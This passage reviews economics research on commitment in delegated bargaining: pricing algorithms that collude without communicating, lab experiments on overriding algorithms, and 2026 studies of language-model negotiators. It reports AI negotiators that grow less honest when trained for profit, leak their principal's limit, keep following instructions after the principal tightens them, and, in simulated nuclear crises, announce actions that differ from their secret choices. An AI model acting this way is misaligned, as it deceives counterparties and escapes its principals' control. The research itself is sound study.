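Both cases are well known partly because of how they ended. The GE hearings produced a transcript of about 10,000 pages, while a firm that quietly raises its final offer leaves almost no public record. Two cases chosen for their contrast therefore cannot show how often firms stand by a commitment. They also cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the stakes, because GE and Ethereum differed in both.

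GE and Ethereum also differed in who could authorise a change. A few GE executives could have improved the offer in an afternoon, but doing so would have made them look ridiculous. Changing Ethereum's ledger required programmers, voters, miners and exchanges to cooperate, which should have made the promise harder to break. But most of them wanted the change, so they made it in about a month. A carmaker that requires several managers to approve any change to its negotiator's limit would have the same weakness if an idle factory would hurt them all. To make its $105 limit believable, the carmaker would have to require the consent of someone who loses nothing if the talks fail.

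## Pricing algorithms in markets and in the laboratory

Many online shops let software set their prices. A manager writes a rule, such as charging 1 per cent less than the cheapest competitor but never less than $8, and the software applies it to thousands of products. The shop has delegated a strategy that it can revise, much as the carmaker has with its AI negotiator. GE and Ethereum are single cases, but shop prices are public, so researchers can record them every hour and see how one firm's software reacts to another's.

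Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, point out that a firm typically changes its pricing program less often than the program changes prices. Between program updates, the firm responds to rivals by a fixed rule, which gives it a short-lived commitment. A price change made under that rule therefore does not revise the commitment.

### How a temporary rule can commit a firm

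Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, model two sellers who set prices with software. Each seller's software follows a rule that gives a price for every price the other might charge, and it reacts almost at once. Customers and chances to revise the rules arrive at random times. A seller with a chance to revise can first test a few prices to learn how the other's rule responds.

Suppose two sellers can each charge either a low or a high price. They earn more if both charge the high price, but each could gain by undercutting the other. A seller then has four possible rules: always charge the low price, always charge the high price, copy the other seller, or do the opposite.

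If seller A always charges the low price, seller B loses nothing by switching to a rule that copies A's price, because both prices stay low for now. When A can next revise its rule, it sees that B is copying. A can then adopt the copying rule too and start with the high price, which B's software will match. After that, neither seller gains by undercutting, because the other's price would fall almost immediately.

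Lamba and Zhuk prove that when sellers choose between two prices, under standard assumptions about profits, both always end up charging the high price. With more prices, both earn more than they would under ordinary competition, and at least one eventually earns close to half of a monopolist's profit, or more. The sellers therefore always collude to some degree, although they never communicate.

In Salcedo's similar 2015 model, firms revise their rules at random times, and rivals can work out the rules between revisions. According to Lamba and Zhuk, Salcedo's main result covers only the limiting case in which chances to revise disappear, a case they consider unrealistic. Their own result allows firms to revise their rules regularly, as long as revisions are rare compared with the software's reactions.

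That condition is easy to meet. If the software reacts within minutes, a firm that reviews its rule every week is committed to that rule for thousands of reactions. A firm that rewrote its rule after every price change would in effect be setting prices by hand, and both sellers could stay at the low price forever. An AI negotiator that exchanges hundreds of messages between its managers' weekly meetings is similarly committed for a short time, whether or not anyone intended it.

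In Lamba and Zhuk's main results, revising a rule does not harm a seller's reputation. The other seller works out the new rule and responds to it, regardless of how many earlier rules the first seller has dropped. Sellers are committed to their rules only because the model assumes that chances to revise are rare, so it cannot explain why a firm that could revise at any moment would choose not to.

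### When revision becomes quicker

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study what a firm gains from a pricing rule that it can seldom change. One firm uses pricing software and can rewrite its rule only in some periods. Its rival sets a price by hand once a period and cares only about that period's profit, which rules out ordinary collusion because both firms would have to value future profits.

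In the numerical example, two firms sell competing products that cost nothing to make. Prices are in arbitrary units, and the firm with the software values future profits as much as present ones.

| The firm's software | The firm's price | The rival's price | The firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts no faster than the rival, and the firm can rewrite the rule every period | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
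| Reacts no faster than the rival, and the firm never rewrites the rule | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Reacts instantly, and the firm can rewrite the rule every period | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Reacts instantly, and the firm never rewrites the rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

In the last case, the software charges 1.93 while the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the software immediately switches to its most profitable response. The rival's best alternative is 1.14, which the software would undercut by charging 1.05. The rival would then earn about 0.76, the same as at 2.15, so it has no reason to change its price.

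However, the firm with the software would like to revise, because it could cut its own price to about 1.38 while the rival charges 2.15 and earn nearly a fifth more in that period. A rival that expected this would not charge 2.15. Brown and MacKay prove that weaker commitment lowers the firm's profit, so the firm earns less when it can revise its rule more often. With instant reactions, its profit falls from 1.21 under a permanent rule to 0.82 under one that it can rewrite every period. The rival earns roughly the same throughout.

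Brown and MacKay expect even a firm that rewrites its pricing rule about once a month to behave much as if the rule were permanent when its rival changes prices daily.

The comparison with the carmaker is imperfect because the two commitments work in opposite directions. The pricing firm is tempted to undercut a rival that has cooperated, and the rival would think it greedy if it saw this, while the carmaker is tempted to pay more than its announced limit, which might make it look weak to a supplier. The pricing firm also needs no commitment to make its threat believable, because it would want to undercut a disobedient rival anyway, whereas the carmaker would rather pay $115 than carry out its threat to go without batteries.

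In this model, a firm that gets a chance to revise its rule chooses the same one again because nothing in the market has changed. The model includes no penalty for changing the rule, so a lack of revisions need not mean that firms fear for their credibility. The same is true of Fey and colleagues' model of crises.

Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that does not know it faces software. The rival tries slightly different prices and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. When the firm uses a simple rule that punishes low prices more than high ones, the rival learns to charge more than it would under ordinary competition. In one simulation, this took about 20 periods. Because the rival forms no opinion of the firm's resolve, it cannot read a revision as weakness. A supplier that responded only to the carmaker's latest offers would behave similarly.

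### Five online retailers

Brown and MacKay's field data cover over-the-counter allergy medicines sold by Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They recorded prices hourly from April 2018 to October 2019 and collected about 3.6 million observations. In their results, they identify the retailers only by letters.

| Retailer | When it usually changes prices | Products with a price change on an average day | Price of identical products compared with A |
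|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | 37% | |
| B | At any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers reacted to the slow ones by comparing weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but did not. In the three days after a change by D, retailer A changed its price for the same product 13 per cent more often than it otherwise would have, and B did so 34 per cent more often. They found no such increase before D's change, which suggests that A and B were reacting to D and not to something that affected all three.

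One vendor advertises that its software responds to competitors within 90 seconds, but A and B took about two to three days to react, perhaps because collecting and processing rivals' prices takes time.

Brown and MacKay inferred from the pattern of prices, without observing the retailers' programs, that A and B were using automatic rules. They inferred the commitment by assuming that firms rewrite such rules less often than the rules change prices. The data therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how often retailers change prices but very little about how often they revise a strategy.

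In these data, firms often left prices unchanged when they could easily have changed them. Retailer C could change any price every morning but changed fewer than one in a hundred. Retailers D and E changed roughly one in seven each week. Presumably, most of the prices they left alone didn't need changing.

Some of the slowness may be deliberate. In an example from the 2019 paper, two firms each earn a profit of 1 if they change prices equally often. If one can change them twice as often, the faster firm earns 1.21 and the slower one 1.08. Both earn more because the slower firm knows that the other will undercut it, and so competes less fiercely. Catching up would reduce the slower firm's profit from 1.08 to 1, so a retailer might refuse faster software even if it were free. Brown and MacKay also list practical explanations, including old computer systems and the difficulty of managing stock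 when prices change every hour.

Neglect can be much worse than this. In 2011 Wired reported on two sellers whose software had set the price of a book about flies on Amazon. One seller's rule multiplied the other's price by 0.9983, and the second seller's rule multiplied the first's by 1.270589. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27 per cent, and it reached nearly $24 million. Leaving these rules in place could not have protected either seller's reputation, so presumably nobody was checking the prices.

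### A laboratory market with an override

Researchers can rarely tell from field data when a manager overrides the software's price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam that let the researchers observe this directly.

Each participant ran one of two firms selling the same product to 60 simulated customers, each willing to pay at most 4. The firm with the lower price served all the customers, and firms with equal prices shared them. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted about 20 rounds on average. Participants played five games, each against a randomly chosen opponent.

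The researchers used an algorithm that had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms. It starts at a price of 4 and stays there while both firms charge 4. If the other firm undercuts it, it drops to 1, and it returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1 in the same round. Two firms using it would each earn 120 a round, which is the highest joint profit possible. Participants practised against the algorithm beforehand and saw how profitable it had been in an earlier experiment.

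A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could let the algorithm set all their prices at the start of a game, but then could not intervene until the next game. The rest could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and override any of them.

| | No algorithm available | Full delegation | Advice with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants using the algorithm, first game | | 70% | 86% |
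| Participants using the algorithm, fifth game | | 47% | 77% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, fifth game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Across all five games, participants chose the algorithm 83 per cent of the time when they could override it and 53 per cent when they could not. A firm might likewise prefer an AI negotiator that its managers can adjust in mid-dispute, even if one that nobody can adjust would be more credible.

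Participants also often overrode the algorithm. When it recommended 4, they followed it between 50 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases. When it first recommended going back to 4 after a spell of low prices, 63 per cent did not follow it.

Overriding the algorithm reduced earnings. Two firms that had both fully delegated pricing to the algorithm earned 120 each per round, while two that had both chosen the algorithm but could override it earned an average of 69. Some participants undercut the recommended price and set off a period of low prices. Others then charged more than 1 when the algorithm recommended 1, which delayed the algorithm's return to 4 even though it looks conciliatory.

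The experiment is some evidence that people will use a power to revise. The participants had practised with the algorithm and knew how much it could earn, yet they often set its recommendations aside, which also bears on whether principals anticipate the harm from revising. Normann and colleagues suggest that people lose trust in an algorithm when a particular recommendation seems costly, for instance just after a rival has undercut them. A manager watching a negotiator hold out at $105 while the factory runs short of batteries might react the same way.

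But these overrides changed only single prices. Participants could not rewrite the algorithm's rule, and they could choose whether to use it only before each game. They had announced nothing, so they broke no promise by changing a price. They faced the same opponent only until the game ended, so they had little reason to build a lasting reputation.

Participants who overrode the algorithm also had little credibility to lose, because the option to override had made the algorithm much harder for opponents to recognise. After each game, Normann and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that their opponent had used it. Under full delegation, the average answer was 81 per cent when the opponent had used it and 38 per cent when the opponent had not. With an override, the answers were 59 and 46 per cent.

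Full delegation left a firm open to exploitation by a rival that had not delegated. The rival could charge 3, take all the customers for one round, then charge 1 and wait for the algorithm to return to 4. Participants did this repeatedly in 44 of the 127 markets where only one firm had delegated. They earned at most 105 a round on average, less than the 120 they could have earned by cooperating, but the firm with the algorithm earned only 21. Normann and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a wish to do better than the opponent.

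This may help explain why fewer people delegated in later games. Someone who dropped the algorithm after such a game was replacing an agent that had done badly. They did so at the first opportunity, and their new opponent knew nothing about the old agent. A carmaker could also replace its agent between contracts, but its suppliers would remember the old one.

### Rules that people revise between games

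Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, let participants write the rules themselves and kept each pair together for all five games. This fixed pairing is closer to the situation of a firm that bargains with the same supplier every year.

The participants used a dashboard modelled on commercial pricing tools. They chose a starting price between 2 and 10, then told the software what to do after winning a sale and after losing one, such as matching the other seller's price or undercutting it by 1. These options produce 67,068 different rules. The software then played 50 periods, during which participants could not intervene. Afterwards, they saw how prices had moved and what both sellers had earned, and could revise their rules before the next game. The analysis covers 966 people.

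The researchers varied the help the dashboard gave. With no help, the average market price was 3.4. A warning about price wars raised it to 4.1. The price was 5.3 when the dashboard also recommended matching the other seller's price, a cooperative rule that participants could fill in with one click. Chatbot advice that favoured no particular strategy made no clear difference.

Making a rule easy to select greatly increased its use. Matching rules made up about 8 per cent of the rules in the group without help and 40 per cent in the group with the one-click option. Hardly anyone invented a rule that undercuts the rival step by step and then jumps back to the highest price, but when a menu offered one ready-made, it accounted for 30 per cent of the rules. A firm that buys an AI negotiator may similarly start with the vendor's default level of toughness without having chosen it as a commitment.

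Participants revised their rules between games. In every group except the one with the one-click recommendation, these revisions made the rules better responses to the opponent's rule over the five games. But average prices showed no clear trend, so the revisions did not on the whole make the market more cooperative or more competitive.

These revisions provide little evidence about credibility, because participants could see the results of the other seller's rule but had received no promise that it would stay the same. Hillenbrand and colleagues were testing how the dashboard's design affects prices, so they did not vary whether a seller learned that its opponent had made a change.

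Language models also designed rules on the same dashboard. Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, produced lower prices than people without help did. GLM-5, a 2026 model, produced higher prices than any group of people when its reasoning mode was on, mostly by starting high and then matching the other seller. A principal that lets an AI system write its bargaining rule may therefore get a fairly cooperative one without asking for it, at least where both sides gain from high prices. The result may not apply to the carmaker and its supplier, because the carmaker wants a low price and the supplier wants a high one.

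### Inertia or fear of losing credibility

A firm may leave a pricing rule unchanged out of inertia, because changing it takes time or nobody has thought about it, or out of fear of what rivals would conclude from a change. Researchers can distinguish inertia from fear only in circumstances where the two would lead the firm to behave differently.

| Circumstance | If inertia keeps the rule in place | If fear for credibility does |
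|---|---|---|
| Changing the rule becomes easier | More revisions | Little difference |
| Rivals can see that the firm has changed the rule | Little difference | Fewer revisions |
| The firm will meet the same rivals again | Little difference | Fewer revisions |
| The change would look like a concession | Little difference | Fewer revisions than for a change that looks tough |

The one-click recommendation shows that ease matters, but mainly when people choose which rule to adopt. None of these studies varied how easy revision was during a dispute.

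The field data cannot show whether making a pricing rule visible matters, because the retailers' rules were private throughout. Fear of losing credibility is therefore an unlikely reason for a retailer to leave its rule alone, since a rival that sees a new price usually cannot tell whether the firm has rewritten its rule or the old rule has reacted to something else. The firm might still worry that a lower price would start a price war, but that worry is about how rivals would respond to the price rather than about its credibility.

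The two experiments differ both in whether opponents met again and in how participants could intervene, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of reputation. Participants in one could override any price during a game, while those in the other could only rewrite their rules between games.

Normann and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether people override an algorithm to make its response softer or tougher. When the algorithm recommended punishing the opponent, participants in effect softened the response by charging more than 1 in about a third or more of cases. They showed no strong reluctance to soften, but they had made no threat and would soon have a new opponent. They might have behaved differently if they had first told the opponent that they would keep charging 1.

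Advertising for pricing software also suggests that the firms that buy it care more about convenience than credibility. Brown and MacKay quote a vendor's slogan, "set it and forget it", and a website's claim that such software prevents rash decisions. Other vendors they quote promise speed. None promises to convince a rival that a rule will last, which a seller worried about credibility would need.

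Inertia is therefore the better explanation for most unchanged pricing rules, but it should matter less for the carmaker. A shop with thousands of products cannot watch every rule, whereas the carmaker's managers have one battery contract to watch and an idle factory to remind them of it. If they still leave the negotiator alone after several weeks, they are less likely to have forgotten about it. They might think the supplier is about to give way or fear for their credibility.

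Online marketplaces may already have the records needed to separate these reasons. A marketplace that provides pricing software can log every change to a seller's rule, and Brown and MacKay note that large platforms can limit how often sellers switch rules. A marketplace could tell rivals about rule changes for a randomly chosen set of products and keep changes private for the rest. If sellers then revised their rules less often for the first set, especially when the change would raise their prices during a price war, inertia alone could not explain the difference.

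## Experiments with AI negotiators

Language models bargain in words as well as prices, so they resemble the carmaker's negotiator more closely than pricing software does. In studies published in 2026, researchers had them negotiate over groceries, supply contracts and imaginary nuclear crises. These experiments provide evidence on how much a principal can change a negotiator's behaviour and how well a firm position works against another AI. They provide much less evidence on revision in the middle of a dispute, because in most of them nobody changes the negotiator until the talks are over.

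### How much a principal can change

*Used Car Salesbots?* measured the effects of training an AI negotiator for profit. A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each round both named a price and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using its share of the gains from trade as the reward.

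Training only the buyer lowered the average price by 45 per cent of the gap between the two sides' limits. Training only the seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. In the second case the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. The trained negotiators also became less honest, although the reward did not depend on honesty. Another language model rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and scored trained buyers 0.35 points lower than before and trained sellers up to 0.72 points lower.

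The researchers trained one model in both roles by having it bargain against itself. It then closed fewer deals than before training and lost up to 14 per cent of the available gains. A carmaker that retrains its negotiator to be tougher may therefore cause more deadlocks, particularly if its suppliers do the same.

Editing the instructions can have a similarly large effect. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the size and price of an order, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The instructions gave each side a patience figure. A figure of 0.9 meant a deal lost 10 per cent of its value with each extra round, while 0.4 meant it lost 60 per cent. In negotiations between OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67 per cent of the gains when it was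 the patient side, and about 26 per cent when the seller was.

A firm can give its negotiator a figure for the loss from waiting that differs from the actual loss. When a seller lost 30 per cent a round by waiting, seven of the nine models earned more on average if their instructions put the loss at 10 per cent. But the other side's instructions also stated the false figure as fact. A supplier that knew the carmaker could write any figure it liked would have reason to doubt it, just as it would doubt the $105.

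Surrogate goals require a more precise change. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested them on 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the amount of money it would have spent on the rumours. The researchers wanted the AI to give in to the substitute threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the real one, and otherwise to behave as before.

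| Method | Match between responses to the substitute and to the real threat | Average change in other decisions about burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the goal in the instructions | Poor | Just over 5 points if the model reasons in writing first, over 10 if it doesn't |
| Fine-tune the model on examples | Best | About 9 points |
| Use separate prompts to detect a substitute threat, translate it into the real one and answer that | Nearly as good as fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

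The fourth method added fine-tuning for the translation step and performed much like the third. The experiments used old models, namely GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers fine-tuned in April 2024. Newer models may follow written instructions more exactly. With these models, the simple instructions also unintentionally changed how the AI answered ordinary threats. A carmaker that adds a paragraph to its negotiator's instructions during a dispute could likewise change more than it meant to.

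A surrogate goal also depends on credibility, since a rival will threaten the substitute only if it believes the AI cares about it. Suppose the rival threatens to burn money, and the principal removes the surrogate goal so that the AI ignores the threat. The principal escapes this threat but looks untrustworthy rather than weak, so next time the rival has reason to threaten something real.

### Principals who like to keep control

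Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied how people use an AI negotiator they don't have to obey. They put 243 participants into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto or change what it did. On every turn, players could choose to act without the AI.

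| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Offers for which participants used it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| What participants did with its help | Changed 29% of the offers it suggested | 31% changed their offer after its comments | They could not change its moves |

The remaining 21 per cent of participants wanted no AI. Those who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. When participants changed the adviser's offers, they made the trade smaller more often than larger.

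Participants relied on the AI least when deciding whether to accept or reject somebody else's offer. They used it for 26 to 29 per cent of those decisions, and less as the game went on. In games with the coach, they kept their first answer 96 per cent of the time. A manager would end a deadlock by accepting an offer, so this is some evidence that principals want to make that decision themselves.

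Keeping control may have been a mistake, because groups with access to the delegate achieved the largest gains, about 8 percentage points more of the possible total than groups without AI. The paper's abstract describes this increase as significant, but it is not significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

Zhu and colleagues also hid from the other players whether an offer came from a person or the AI. Participants therefore could not make an offer more believable by giving up control, or look weak by taking it back. A carmaker negotiating with a supplier might have a better reason to delegate than these participants.

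There is less evidence about negotiators that firms already use. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses AI agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also list safeguards around such systems, including approval rules, procedures for referring problems upwards and points where a person must sign off. They left these safeguards out of their experiment to study the models alone, and give no figures for how often people step in.

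Some of these safeguards exist to catch errors. In 19 per cent of negotiations, the weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted a contract that lost money for one side, although their instructions forbade it. The stronger models did so in less than 1 per cent. A manager who overrides a weak model can plausibly say that it miscalculated. As models improve, suppliers will have less reason to believe that explanation, so an override may look more like a concession.

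Principals may also fail to notice that their negotiator is doing badly. In a pilot at Anthropic, AI agents traded employees' belongings without seeking approval for each step. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, notes that better models got better prices, but users did not notice the difference. People who don't notice a poor result have no reason to revise the negotiator, whatever they think about credibility.

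### How AI counterparties respond to firmness

An AI negotiator often earns more by holding out against another AI. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and then the two swapped roles. Agreement took about 0.4 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller, and it earned an average of $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 may also have bargained better in other ways, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference.

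The results for patience are similar, but weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on who gets what, and attribute to it 90 per cent of the variation that their experimental conditions explained. But those conditions explained only about 15 per cent of all the variation in the buyer's share. Much of the rest came from chance and from differences between providers, which that calculation left out.

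Even an unjustified demand can succeed. *Used Car Salesbots?* also tested five untrained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in negotiations where only one side knew the other's limit. With all five models, the uninformed side did better, although economic theory predicts the opposite. A GPT-5.2 buyer that did not know the seller's limit got 66 per cent of the gains, compared with 53 per cent when both sides knew everything.

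In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a demand the other side could not accept. It then conceded a lot and still came out ahead. The paper compares this ignorance to a commitment, citing Schelling. The informed side seems to have settled too readily because it knew a deal was possible.

This is weak evidence that an AI counterparty does not punish a retreat heavily. However, an opening demand is not a declared final offer, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a retreat could not affect how they treated the other side in the next deal. If the supplier's AI negotiator also lacks memory, the carmaker's reputation with it depends on which records the supplier's staff include in its instructions.

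An AI counterparty may also make little use of what it knows about the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told language models what the other side valued. The models described these preferences accurately in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better terms. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. A supplier's AI negotiator might similarly recognize that the carmaker lacks resolve and still not ask for more.

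Liang and Xu suggest that a limit on the number of rounds could act as a commitment. If the supplier knows that the carmaker's negotiator will stop after five rounds, it gains nothing by waiting for a sixth. But nearly every firm could open new talks after the fifth round, so the limit would work only if the supplier believed that the carmaker wouldn't. Liang and Xu leave this idea for future research. In their experiment, both sides knew that the talks would end after ten rounds, and the researchers did not compare different limits.

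They make the same suggestion about automatic checks that block unprofitable contracts. These checks might be more believable than a bargaining limit, because a firm has good reason to keep them even when nobody is negotiating. But the carmaker's check would block only prices above $120, so it would not help to defend $105.

### Simulated crises between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is a direct study of how AI systems judge one another's threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, every model announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It also assessed its opponent's credibility and predicted the opponent's next move.

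The models treated unkept threats as a sign of weakness. In one game, Claude wrote that its opponent's credibility was "shattered" because it had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice. In another, Claude was close to victory when GPT-5.2 failed to carry out a nuclear threat. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", but GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won.

Gemini made a similar mistake to Claude's, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through shortly before GPT-5.2 defeated it. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. An AI rival may therefore read a retreat as weakness and misjudge what the other side will do next.

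The models could give ground in eight ways, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If either is true of commercial AI negotiators, a deadlock between two of them might last until a person stepped in.

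The design of the games makes these results hard to apply to a supply contract. Some scenarios stated that backing down could lose a country its allies, and the models had to comment on credibility every turn, so their attention to reputation is not surprising. Payne also designed the games so that the models' memory of most past actions faded, but not their memory of cases where the opponent had gone much further than it announced. A surprise attack therefore did more lasting damage to a model's reputation than a retreat.

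Firmness was also less useful here than in the bargaining experiments. Payne reports that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. A seller that refuses to lower its price costs the buyer some money at worst, while giving way to a nuclear threat may seem more dangerous than fighting. The models also acted for themselves throughout, with no principal who could revise their instructions.

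### Revisions during a negotiation

In freight transport, firms routinely revise their negotiators' targets during talks. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes American brokers who negotiate thousands of rates a day with trucking companies, using pricing software that can change its target at any time. In 2026, a disruption in the Strait of Hormuz raised diesel futures by 14 per cent in a day, and brokers had to revise their targets in hundreds of negotiations at once.

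Fear of losing credibility evidently does not stop these brokers from intervening with their negotiators. But Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom work in the industry, worry about how a revision looks. If the target falls, an ordinary bargaining formula may produce a lower offer than the one before, withdrawing the earlier offer, which trucking companies take as a sign of bad faith.

The system can change its target without ever lowering an offer. Suppose a broker has offered $1,900 for a journey and is prepared to go up to a target of $2,000. If the target falls to $1,850, the system keeps offering $1,900. If the target rises to $2,100, the system finds where $1,900 lies on the new schedule of concessions and continues upwards from there. In 115,125 simulated negotiations, it never withdrew an offer.

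This protects a buyer that hardens its position. The carmaker wants to soften its position, and raising its offer withdraws nothing. The same method would still help the carmaker hide a revision, because its offers would climb gradually instead of jumping to $115, but it could not hide that the carmaker had called $105 final.

Liu also included revisions in a test of 17 open models that negotiated for consumers over matters such as refunds and medical bills. In 30 per cent of the situations, a simulated principal tightened its limit in the third turn. Of the agreements that the models reached afterwards, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one. An AI negotiator may therefore keep following its old instructions after its principal revises them in a hurry.

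The negotiator may also reveal the revision. It disclosed its principal's limit to the other side in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Even if the carmaker kept its new instructions secret, its negotiator could tell the supplier that the carmaker can now pay $115.

None of the experiments described here compares a rival's beliefs or demands when a principal revises its negotiator's commitments mid-dispute with those when it does not. The counterparty in Liu's experiment followed a script, so it could not infer anything from a change in the principal's limit. Nguyen and colleagues changed the target in every negotiation, so they had no unrevised group for comparison. Their bargaining methods also conceded at different speeds, so a difference in agreement rates would not isolate the effect of withdrawing an offer.

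### New models as cover for a concession

Routine updates can hide a concession, as an earlier example showed, but only if firms replace their negotiators' models often. The studies give a rough idea of how quickly new models appear. Payne's paper of February 2026 tested GPT-5.2. By May, *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, included GPT-5.4, and *Used Car Salesbots?* tested GPT-5.5 the same year. But firms don't have to adopt each new model, and Liang and Xu were still using GPT-5.2 in July. The carmaker would therefore often have a new model to blame, though it is less clear how often firms switch.

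AI negotiators also make large concessions when nobody has revised their instructions. In one example from *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-5.4, acting as the seller, opened at 55, came down in small steps to 34.9, and then accepted 29.72. A buyer could not have told whether somebody had changed the seller's instructions halfway through.

A change in the middle of a dispute may still show up in the offers. When *Used Car Salesbots?* trained one model in both roles, its messages remained much the same bland pleasantries, but its price offers went beyond what the other side could accept. A supplier that recorded the carmaker's offers would have a good chance of noticing a change like that.

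The size of the change is also a clue. The table rescales some average results from *Used Car Salesbots?* and from Liang and Xu to the $20 range between the supplier's limit of $100 and the carmaker's limit of $120.

| Change | Effect on the buyer's share of the gains | Equivalent change in the carmaker's price |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a GPT-5.2 buyer with GPT-5-mini, against a GPT-5.2 seller | 3 points lower | About $0.50 higher |
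| Replace a Qwen3-Max buyer with GPT-5.2, against a Gemini 3 Pro seller | 18 points lower | About $3.60 higher |
| Make the seller the patient side instead of the buyer, in both sides' instructions | 41 points lower | About $8 higher |
| Train the buyer for profit | 45 points higher | About $9 lower |
| Raise the carmaker's offer from $105 to $115 | 50 points lower | $10 higher |

In these examples, replacing the model changed the price much less than retraining it or rewriting its instructions did. A supplier that saw a $10 jump would have reason to suspect that the carmaker's managers had made a decision. The comparison is rough because the studies involved different goods and the figures are averages over many negotiations, from which a single deal can differ a lot.

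A jump in the offer is stronger evidence of a deliberate concession when routine updates rarely cause one. In the earlier example, a new version had a one in sixteen chance of being a deliberate concession. Suppose every deliberate concession raises the offer by $10, but only one routine update in fifty does. A supplier that sees a new version and a $10 jump should then put the chance of a deliberate concession at 77 per cent. If one routine update in five causes such a jump, the chance is only 25 per cent.

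If the carmaker uses a commercial model, the supplier can also buy access to it and test whether the new version generally concedes sooner than the old one. The supplier won't have the carmaker's instructions, but if the two versions bargain alike in its tests, blaming the software becomes less convincing.

Replacing the model therefore disguises a small concession better than a large one. The carmaker could install a new version and let its offer rise by a dollar a week, but reaching $115 would take ten weeks, and the factory might run out of batteries first.
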